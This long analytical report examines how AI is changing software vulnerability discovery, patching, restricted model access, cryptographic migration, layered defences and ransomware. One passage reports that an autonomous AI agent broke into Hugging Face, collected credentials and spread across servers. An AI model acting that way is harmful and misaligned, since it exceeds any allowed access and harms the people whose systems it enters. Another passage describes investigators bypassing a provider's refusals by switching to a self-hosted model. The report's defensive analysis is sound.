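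The share of Anthropic's reports found to be real varies with who checks them. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritises the ones that look serious. The firms also count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Stenberg's results were much worse. According to Poireault's and VulnCheck's accounts of his post, he received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were undecided. Many experts had already searched curl, so it probably has fewer real flaws than most projects.

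Severity ratings should help maintainers choose what to fix first, but they are less useful if nearly everything is rated urgent. Garrity compared the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there. The outside firms agreed with Claude's exact grade in 88% of cases. Anthropic attributes the maintainers' lower ratings to project-specific rules, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. Decisions about what to repair should rely on the maintainers' ratings.

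In October Anthropic began letting projects sign up to receive its model's reports immediately, without Anthropic checking them first. This speeds up delivery by moving the checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with serious reports, so it was not intended for those with the longest queues. By contrast, Cornelißen reports that Stenberg's project, curl, has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public since 26 October, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports.

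Cornelißen's small project suggests an alternative. It used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, checked each one and reported it with evidence that a maintainer could follow. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen reported that figure himself, and it comes from a few projects whose maintainers may have been willing or well staffed. Checking each flaw before reporting it also limits how many a team can report, and any attacker with a similar model could find and exploit the unreported ones.

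Funding can pay for more people to work through the backlog of fixes. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Split evenly among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, the fund would provide about $51,000 each, well below a year's pay for an experienced programmer in most rich countries.

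Meanwhile, disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027 and that Anthropic made it because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. A shorter deadline gives projects that can keep up a reason to fix flaws sooner, but if a project's backlog is longer than 30 days, attackers could read about a flaw before a fix exists.

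### AI-written patches

If repair is the slow step, AI could help by writing the patches too. Companies already use it to patch their own code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers patched in a typical month of Glasswing. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing code they own, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. It does not say how many of the patches later needed correction.

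A patch can stop the reported crash and still be wrong. In the FFmpeg flaw, the program used one number to mean "this space is empty", but a video frame with an extremely large number of parts could give a real part the same number. A hasty patch might reject only the test file that came with the report, while a good one would ensure that the number never has both meanings, without refusing genuine videos. Both would pass a test that only replays the crash, so someone who knows the program has to review the patch. This review accounts for the four hours in the third row of the table.

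The Hacker News cites the security companies 1Password and Veracode for evidence that AI-written patches can introduce new risks, and quotes a finding that AI introduced risks in roughly 44% of code-generation tasks. The rate for patches could be much lower, because that figure covers writing code in general, while repairing a known flaw is a narrower job and existing tests can catch some mistakes. People also write faulty patches, as the OpenSSL developers did in 2002.

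The earlier formula can show how much this matters. If each repair adds *q* new flaws on average, the number of flaws settles at

N = b / [r(1 − q)].

At q = 10%, a program ends up with 11% more flaws than it would with perfect patches, and at q = 44%, it ends up with 79% more. AI patching would still leave fewer flaws than perfect human patching if it made repair more than 1.11 times as fast at q = 10%, or more than 1.8 times as fast at q = 44%.

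The calculation counts all flaws equally, which favours fast patching. A new flaw in a widely used encryption library could do more harm than a dozen old ones in a program that few people run. Maintainers could review AI patches lightly where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and spend their limited time on code where a mistake would be harmful or hard to reverse.

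## How much time restricted access and secrecy buy

Maintainers can tolerate a backlog of unfixed flaws as long as attackers can't find them. An AI developer can lengthen that period by giving defenders a strong model before releasing it to everyone, and someone who discovers a weakness can do so by warning the owners without explaining the method. Both give defenders a *head start*, the time they have a capability or a warning before attackers do, but neither helps systems that nobody will ever patch.

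### Why the lead runs out

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) defines the buffer as starting when people can clearly foresee what a model will let attackers do and ending when models with that ability are widely available. The price of building the best model keeps rising, but the price of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, and a criminal needs only the fixed level. Toner writes that a job that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

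Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the trend into two effects. Under the access effect, more groups can afford a given ability each year. Under the performance effect, everyone gets more for the same money, including the richest developers, who therefore tend to reach new abilities first. If a model costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor k each year, a group with a budget of b can afford it after

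log(C/b) / log(k) years.

Someone with a $1 million budget would have to wait two years to train the equivalent of a $100 million model if training costs fall tenfold a year, or 3.3 years if they fall fourfold a year. An *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run, shortens the wait because others can use it without paying to train it.

Toner was arguing against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding model files and building in safeguards. She expects such controls to become more invasive and less effective as the amount of hardware needed falls. She supports short delays, and she wants better forecasting, which would give defenders more time by warning them earlier. Bernardi and colleagues had also treated adaptation as a complement to restrictions rather than a replacement.

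Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or the operators of critical infrastructure might need more time than the buffer gives them.

### Measuring the lead

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

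Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag in July. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and then on its simulated networks. The earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and on the networks it matched one released just under seven months before it. The security research group Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag for general ability.

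| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short security tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Whole attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of security task a model can complete | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined score on cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

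Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 5.7 months. With a lag of 5.7 months, open models could complete tasks about half as long as the best models could.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the open model GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" on cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. That result doesn't support the claim Uren made in June 2026, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had closed the gap and the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos Preview no longer mattered. Uren was right that the gap was narrowing, though, since AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated a longer lag, but it used different tests, so its figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

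AISI also warned that its result could not predict how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't settle this either. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model was level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. That range runs from late March to late April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within it, on 7 April.

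The lag between closed and open models is a rough guide to when attackers catch up, since they can also misuse a closed model, as the group that used Claude Code in 2025 did. Once an open model is good enough, its developer cannot monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Open models are also cheaper to run. One long network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

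### What fits into six months

Earlier defensive changes give some idea of how much people can finish in a six-month head start.

| Task | What happened before | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the biggest websites | Nearly all the top 100 fixed Heartbleed within a day | Finished |
| Update a browser that updates itself | Chrome patches reached half of computers in 15 days and 90% in 246 | Most computers done |
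| Update a program that relies on its user | Flash Player patches took 247 days to reach half | Under half done |
| Spread a large system update | Microsoft had distributed Windows XP's Service Pack 2 to 59% after 11 months | Well short of complete |
| Replace equipment in shops | Chip terminals reached 80% of US storefronts in nearly four years | Barely begun |
| Change the language programmers use | Android took about six years to bring memory-safety flaws below 20% | Barely begun |

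If defenders have 180 days to patch 90% of the systems that will ever be patched, the exposure formula implies that they need a patch half-life of 54 days or less. Automatic updates can achieve this, but many other kinds of software cannot be patched that quickly.

Software makers and owners also have to share the six months. If makers need four months to find the flaws and write the patches, owners have two months left, and the half-life they need falls to 18 days. Glasswing began with this kind of head start, and nearly seven months later maintainers had still not patched most of the open-source flaws reported to them, though many of the reports were recent.

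The lead can disappear sooner for an individual flaw once its fix is public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test from late October in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker in this case doesn't need the best closed model, so restricting access to it gives users no extra time to update. Mozilla could help more by shortening the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it.

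A head start is therefore most useful for work that a few well-staffed companies can do for everyone else, such as patching a cloud service or changing a browser's defaults. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" of months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants, which the letter singled out as targets, depend heavily on the slower kinds of work in the table.

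### Who gets early access

Developers have increasingly released security abilities in tiers, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded access for vetted security teams (The Hacker News). OpenAI decided in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It planned to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

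Even Z.ai, which releases open-weight models, first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model. Restricted access at an open-weight developer can therefore delay wider use by a few weeks, but after that the developer has no control over who uses the model.

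Vetting favours organisations that developers already know or that can show they do security work. A school district with one overworked administrator is unlikely to apply and would struggle to use the results if it did. Volunteer maintainers have the skill but often lack the time. Security researchers who have no employer, or who live in countries that an American company hesitates to serve, may have both the skill and the time but still find it hard to prove that they are not attackers.

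Small organisations without access can still benefit through some of their suppliers. If a school's email runs on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft can search the code for flaws and deploy the fix without the school doing anything. The school doesn't get this benefit for software that it runs itself or that a local contractor wrote for it. Tiered access therefore works best when those who have access can also repair the systems of organisations without it.

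The tiers could admit more people, but that would raise the risk that one is an attacker. Suppose a developer admits 1,000 applicants, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an attacker whom its vetting missed. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or 39%. With 10,000 admitted applicants it is over 99%. At that size the developer has to rely on monitoring how people use the model, which it can do only while the model runs on the developer's own computers.

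### The December 2026 cryptography warning

*Public-key cryptography* lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key, and lets a software maker sign an update so that anyone can check where it came from. Most of it uses RSA or elliptic curves, which depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore published *post-quantum* replacements in August 2024 that depend on different problems.

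On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, told the owners of those networks to speed up the move to post-quantum methods immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and discovery dates, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum replacements don't share the weaknesses.

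This case is an unusually good test of the value of a head start, because the remedy existed more than two years before the warning. The companies' secrecy gives owners time to find and replace the old methods everywhere they use them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline for adopting quantum-resistant encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems first. Few other organisations have comparable engineers or control as much of their own software. The British government's 2025 timetable gave organisations until 2028 to make a plan, until 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. After the American warning, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to act on those timelines. An existing plan set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for American national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster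 move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Progress varies widely between kinds of cryptography. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key agreement. Adoption was quick because browser makers and Cloudflare changed the defaults, so visitors didn't have to do anything. Websites still proved their identity with older kinds of signature at that time, and Cloudflare's figure doesn't cover private networks or machinery. The NSA singles out the signatures that devices use to check their built-in software, because owners may find these difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

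Time also runs out sooner for some data than for others. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for quantum computers that applies equally here. If data must stay secret for x years, the migration takes y years and attackers get a working method in z years, the data is at risk when

x + y > z.

A login code that expires in minutes is safe if the migration finishes before attackers have the method. Medical records that must stay private for ten years, sent over a network that will take two more years to migrate, are safe only if attackers need more than 12 years to get the method. Migration cannot protect traffic that attackers have already copied, and each month of delay lets them copy another month of it, even if the companies keep their secret throughout.

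### Whether someone else finds the same thing

Withholding a discovery gains time only until somebody else makes it. The best-known estimate of how long that takes comes from RAND's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which examined about 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile. The exploits and the flaws behind them survived for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated from bug records that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. The RAND figure counts only public rediscovery, so it leaves out rivals who found a flaw and kept quiet. The higher figure comes from widely searched programs such as browsers, where people would be expected to find the same flaws more often.

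Both rates describe people searching without modern AI. The table shows how long a secret would last at these rates and at a much higher hypothetical rate.

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Secret holds for 7 months | For 5 years | For 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 97% | 75% | 59% |
| 20% | 88% | 33% | 13% |
| 80% | 39% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed themselves about seven months, while the British timetable gives organisations nine years. At the old rates, secrecy could plausibly last seven months but not nine years. At 80%, it would probably not last even seven months.

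The true rediscovery rate is probably well above the old estimates. Two companies found weaknesses in the same period, though they don't say whether these were the same weaknesses. Other developers are only months behind the leaders, and the announcement encourages them by showing that such a search can succeed. On the other hand, the old estimates come from software flaws, and a weakness in mathematics that cryptographers had studied for decades may be much harder to find. The companies have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

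Attackers might rediscover a flaw that is kept secret, but publishing it immediately guarantees that they can learn of it. The chance of rediscovery is therefore a better argument for keeping flaws secret only briefly than for publishing them at once. Anthropic seems to decide case by case. In July 2026, it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data and messages. Neither attack affected a system in use.

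### What secrecy costs everyone else

A small organisation loses little by not knowing the method, because it could not have used it anyway. It loses more by not knowing which algorithms are affected, because it can't tell what to replace first. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" is affected. That covers most of the world's public-key cryptography. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which would make some of the replacement work less urgent. Naming the algorithm would help owners set priorities, but it would also tell attackers where to look.

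Outsiders can't check the claim, and both companies gain from appearing to have powerful models, but some evidence supports them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid. This may not be a fully independent check, because his agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and he did not say whether British experts had reproduced it. The companies are also paying to bring forward their own migrations, which they would be less likely to do if they were exaggerating.

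Better checks exist for some kinds of attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a July post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. An attack that only makes a cipher somewhat faster to break is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. A company can also demonstrate a practical attack without explaining it, by forging a signature that outsiders have chosen, although that would reveal which algorithm is broken. For a theoretical weakness, it could publish a hash of the proof, as Anthropic does for its Glasswing findings. The hash would later show that the company had the proof on that date, but not that the proof was correct.

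Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that the middle of a migration is the best time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because people can still test the new methods before everyone depends on them. But AI may also find weaknesses in the new methods. On 30 November Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the kind of mathematics they use, though the NCSC and the joint statement treat this as a separate matter. Because of the risk that the new methods prove weak, the NSA advises buying equipment with spare memory and processing power, so that owners can change algorithms again through an update. Without that spare capacity, they may have to replace the hardware.

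## Limiting damage when the method is new

A head start helps only if somebody on the defenders' side knows about the weakness, because nobody can write a patch or a specific warning for a method that only the attacker knows. System owners can still limit the harm with defences that restrict what intruders can do, however they got in.

### Defences that don't depend on the method

If an attacker uses an unknown flaw to take over a clerk's laptop at an accounting firm, the damage depends largely on choices the firm made long before.

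*Least privilege* means that each account gets only the access its owner needs. If a clerk at a firm with 600 clients can open the files of only 12, an attacker using the clerk's account can open only the same 12. If the firm has separated its networks, the clerk's laptop can't connect directly to the payroll server or the backups, and the attacker needs another way into each. Monitoring software can raise an alarm when an account that normally opens 20 files a day starts copying thousands, even if nothing on the laptop matches a known attack. Requiring a wait or a second person's approval before many files can be deleted at once gives staff time to respond to the alarm. If all of this fails, the firm can rebuild from its backups, provided that somebody has tested them by restoring a system.

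The firm could also give attackers fewer places to start by exposing fewer services to the internet. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations hit by a *ransomware* attack, in which criminals typically encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Of the 1,022 attacks that began with a software flaw, a stolen password or password guessing, 38% started at an exposed application or system.

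Each of these defences can slow down work, annoy staff or cost money, so an organisation needs some idea of how many are enough.

### How layers add up

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works this out for a future in which AI multiplies the number of attacks. Worms repeat one technique, so a defence that stops the first attempt usually stops them all. Lohn instead assumes that AI lets attackers try something different each time. If an attacker has to get past *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

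L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

L is the chance that at least one attempt gets past every defence. With ten defences and 1,000 attempts, L is 62% if each defence fails half the time and 10% if each fails 40% of the time. Adding three defences that also fail half the time would lower L from 62% to 11%. At that failure rate, one extra defence offsets a doubling of attempts, and ten offset a thousandfold increase.

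In a second version of the model, each defence only delays the attacker by a time τ, during which the defenders notice attackers at a rate λ. The chance of passing one defence unnoticed is then e^(−λτ), which replaces *p*. Here λτ is the time the attacker needs for each defence divided by the average time the defenders need to notice. The table applies this to ten defences that each take the attacker an hour.

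| Average time to notice | Chance of passing one defence | At least one success in 1,000 attempts | In 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 61% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 90 minutes | 51% | 72% | Nearly 100% |
| 60 minutes | 37% | 4.4% | 99% |
| 45 minutes | 26% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 14% | Under 0.001% | 0.02% |

Small changes in the relative speed of attackers and defenders greatly change the chance of a breach. Noticing an attack in 60 minutes instead of 90 cuts the chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts from 72% to 4.4%. A rule that adds half an hour to each of the attacker's steps has the same effect. But if defenders need 60 minutes and attackers halve their time per defence, the chance rises from 4.4% to 99.9%. The number of attempts matters less than speed, since defenders who notice in 41 minutes instead of 60 can withstand 100 times as many attempts at the same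 risk.

If both sides speed up equally, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but faster attackers can make more attempts. Lohn doesn't predict which side AI will speed up more. Some parts of an attack are hard to accelerate, because victims take time to answer a phishing message and files can't leave faster than the network carries them. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow attacks by requiring human approval, limiting transfer speeds or locking accounts after failed logins.

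Attackers may also learn from their failures. In Lohn's third version, a defence that an attacker has beaten stays beaten until the defenders discover the attack. If each of ten defences fails half the time, an attacker who starts over on every attempt needs about 1,000 attempts on average, while one who keeps every gain needs about 20. The attacker who keeps every gain will eventually get through unless the defenders discover the attack.

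Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences, each of which takes 20 attempts on average to break. If defenders notice 5% of attempts, the chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%. If they notice 10%, the chance is about one in 100 million, and if they notice 2.5%, a breach is practically certain. The example assumes that defenders repair everything an attacker has broken whenever they discover the attack.

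### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of separate defences is valid only if they fail independently. Lohn gives every defence the same average strength, which is a cautious assumption when some are stronger than others, but this doesn't account for a weakness they share. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 turns up an administrator's password that gets past every defence. With ten defences that each fail 40% of the time, the chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts rises from 10% to 67%. Adding ten more defences would lower it only to 63%, whereas keeping the original ten and making the shared weakness ten times rarer would lower it to 19%.

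Many companies control access to nearly everything through one sign-in system, such as Microsoft's Active Directory. Mandiant describes attackers who exploited mistakes in its configuration to create administrator accounts for themselves. Others attacked the software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine, which let them lock all of those servers at once. The usual security programs often can't run on that software, so they raised no alarm. Mandiant recommends giving such systems their own local accounts, separate from the main sign-in system. This makes the existing layers of defense more independent without adding a new one.

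A defence can also cover most systems but be missing from the one an attacker tries. In Sophos' survey, 97% of the organisations whose attackers used stolen passwords had some form of extra sign-in step. Sophos suspects that many of them had not applied it to every system. The survey covers only victims, so the figure doesn't show that extra steps seldom work.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

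In Mandiant's investigations, the median time between a break-in and its discovery rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes this largely to cases of espionage and of North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers, both of which had a median of 122 days. So the rise doesn't show that the typical company became worse at noticing break-ins. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier.

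The median time to discovery is a poor measure of defence against ransomware because victims often first learn of the intrusion from the attacker, as they did in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. If gangs strike sooner, the median falls even if defenders have not improved.

Defenders may still have time to prevent serious damage after the 22-second handover between criminal groups, because the second group can wait before using its preinstalled tools. But they have lost the hours when the access was waiting for a buyer. Kutscher reports that in 30% of ransomware intrusions, up from 15% in 2024, the attackers came in through a foothold that another group had established. Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat an alert about minor malware as an emergency.

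Detecting an attack does not prevent damage if nobody acts in time. In Sophos' survey, 61% of victims said their firewall had detected the attack before the ransomware ran, yet half of these still had their data encrypted. Among the few whose firewall never detected the attack, 71% had their data encrypted. Organisations with better firewalls probably have better security in other ways too, so the difference may overstate what detection achieved.

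Intruders can stay in a network for longer than its owner keeps the records needed to investigate them. Mandiant found that intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a program that hides on network equipment, lasted an average of 393 days. Many companies keep activity records for only 90 days, so they can't establish how the intruders got in or what they took over the following year.

### Ransomware and backups

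Ransomware gangs used to depend on encryption, and a good backup lets victims restore encrypted data however the gang got in. Among organisations whose data attackers encrypted, the share that restored it from backups fell from 73% in Sophos' 2022 survey to 54% in 2025, then rose to 66% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 48% paid and got data back, so at least 14% did both. Recovery cost an average of $1.7 million, not counting any ransom.

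Coveware, an extortion-response firm owned by the backup company Veeam, has the longest recent quarterly series on how often victims pay. Its *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest rate it had recorded. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports a similar fall at the security firm GuidePoint, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

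| Source | Cases | Earlier share paying | Latest share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware by Veeam | Its own clients | 28% (early 2024) | 19% (spring 2026) |
| Hinton | GuidePoint's clients | 50% (summer 2025) | 21% (summer 2026) |
| Computing | Chainalysis' estimate | 78.9% (2022) | 28.8% (2025) |
| Sophos | Victims with encrypted data | 56% (2024) | 48% (2026) |

The payment rates differ partly because the groups differ. Sophos' 48% excludes organisations that stopped the attack before encryption. Attackers encrypted data at 56% of the victims surveyed, so the 48% that paid make up about 27% of all victims surveyed. GuidePoint's figures represent nine paying clients and then about six. All four series fall, though, so the direction is much more certain than the size of the decline.

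A smaller share of ransomware victims paid in 2025, but Computing reports that the gangs' total revenue hardly changed because the payments victims did make were larger. Claimed attacks rose by 50% that year. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. Counts like this usually come from websites where gangs name victims who have refused to pay, so the counts can also rise because more victims refuse.

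### From locked files to leaks, and back

Gangs responded to backups by stealing data and threatening to publish it, since a backup can't prevent a leak. It is unclear how common this has become. Coveware by Veeam saw data theft in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. Among Sophos' respondents, 16% had data both encrypted and stolen, and another 2% faced extortion without encryption. Coveware's cases probably overrepresent theft because its clients are organisations that wanted help with an extortion demand, while some of Sophos' respondents may not have known that they had lost data.

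Threatening to leak stolen data has also become less profitable. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the CL0P gang repeatedly used zero-days in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | Nearly 25% |
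| GoAnywhere, early 2023 | 100 to 150 | Nearly 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded |

The shares of victims who paid are estimates from the cases Coveware handled. Although MOVEit's share was only 2.5%, it probably had 50 to 75 paying victims, more than either earlier campaign. A lower success rate protects the average victim, but a gang can make up for it for a while by attacking more victims.

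Part of the decline had other causes, such as the low sensitivity of the data in the Cleo case. But in 2025 CL0P stole sensitive business records through a flaw in Oracle software, and victims couldn't easily work out what it had taken. These conditions should have favoured the gang, yet few victims even replied. According to Coveware, this was because companies and their lawyers had learned that paying doesn't remove the duty to notify regulators or guarantee that the thieves will delete the stolen data. When police raided the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that it had promised paying victims it would delete.

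This is unusually good evidence that people can adapt to an attack without fixing the vulnerability it exploits. The zero-days still worked, but the threat that followed them had become much less effective. Adaptation took about three years and several large thefts, and it did not help the people whose records the gang had stolen.

Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) predicts that some gangs will go back to disrupting their victims because the results are more predictable. Mandiant saw ransomware groups in 2025 search for backups and delete them before encrypting anything. A company therefore needs copies that nobody can alter and that the main network's administrators can't delete. It also needs copies from before the break-in. If intruders have been inside for 14 days and the company keeps backups for seven, every copy may contain their software.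 Mandiant recommends a separate environment where staff can clean and check systems before reconnecting them.

### AI on the defenders' side

Monitoring for unusual behaviour produces many false alarms, so security teams often raise the threshold for an alert. Lohn suggests that AI could investigate more alerts, which would let teams lower the threshold. In the example with 100,000 learning attackers, raising the share of attempts noticed from 5% to 10% helps defenders far more than halving the number of attackers.

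Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a first-hand account of an incident in which both the attack and the defense used AI. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems. A malicious dataset had run code on a machine that processes uploads. The agent then collected passwords and access keys and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later identified its own models as the source.

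Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the connections the model drew between them revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, work out which credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days, but the estimate isn't based on a comparison. Most of the analysis came after the intruder had spread, so it helped staff decide what to repair more than it helped them stop the attack. As one of its fixes, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

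For its analysis, Hugging Face first tried leading models that AI companies run on their own servers. It had to submit the attacker's real commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company.

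Hugging Face doesn't regard this as an argument against safeguards. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma, points out that no leading provider offered investigators a verified way around the refusals. Anthropic has since widened access for vetted security teams, which should help those that apply in advance. A team that applies during a break-in would probably wait too long, so most organisations need the approval, like the backup, in place before an attack.

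## Organisations and devices that fall behind

Hugging Face had engineers who could switch to another AI model in the middle of an investigation, but many smaller organisations have nobody whose main job is security.

Averages hide this difference. Suppose 90 of 100 organisations install a patch in 7 days and the other ten take 300 days. The median is 7 days and the mean is 36. If the faster 90 halve their time, the median falls to 3.5 days and the mean to 33, but the other ten are still vulnerable to an attack that begins on day 30, and an attacker who scans the whole internet will find them. So the claim that defenders adapt holds best for organisations that were already careful.

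Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organisations that fall behind *trailing-edge organisations*. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted an extra sign-in step. Murphy and Stone think that many organisations won't invest in AI for defence, or won't do so in time, whereas much of the debate about whether AI favours attackers or defenders assumes that both sides will.

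### Why attackers left most of them alone

Many people and companies with poor security have never suffered a serious attack. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft research report, argues that this is because attackers who work at scale have to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than they are worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who spend effort on each victim have to ignore the great majority of people, because few are worth the effort.

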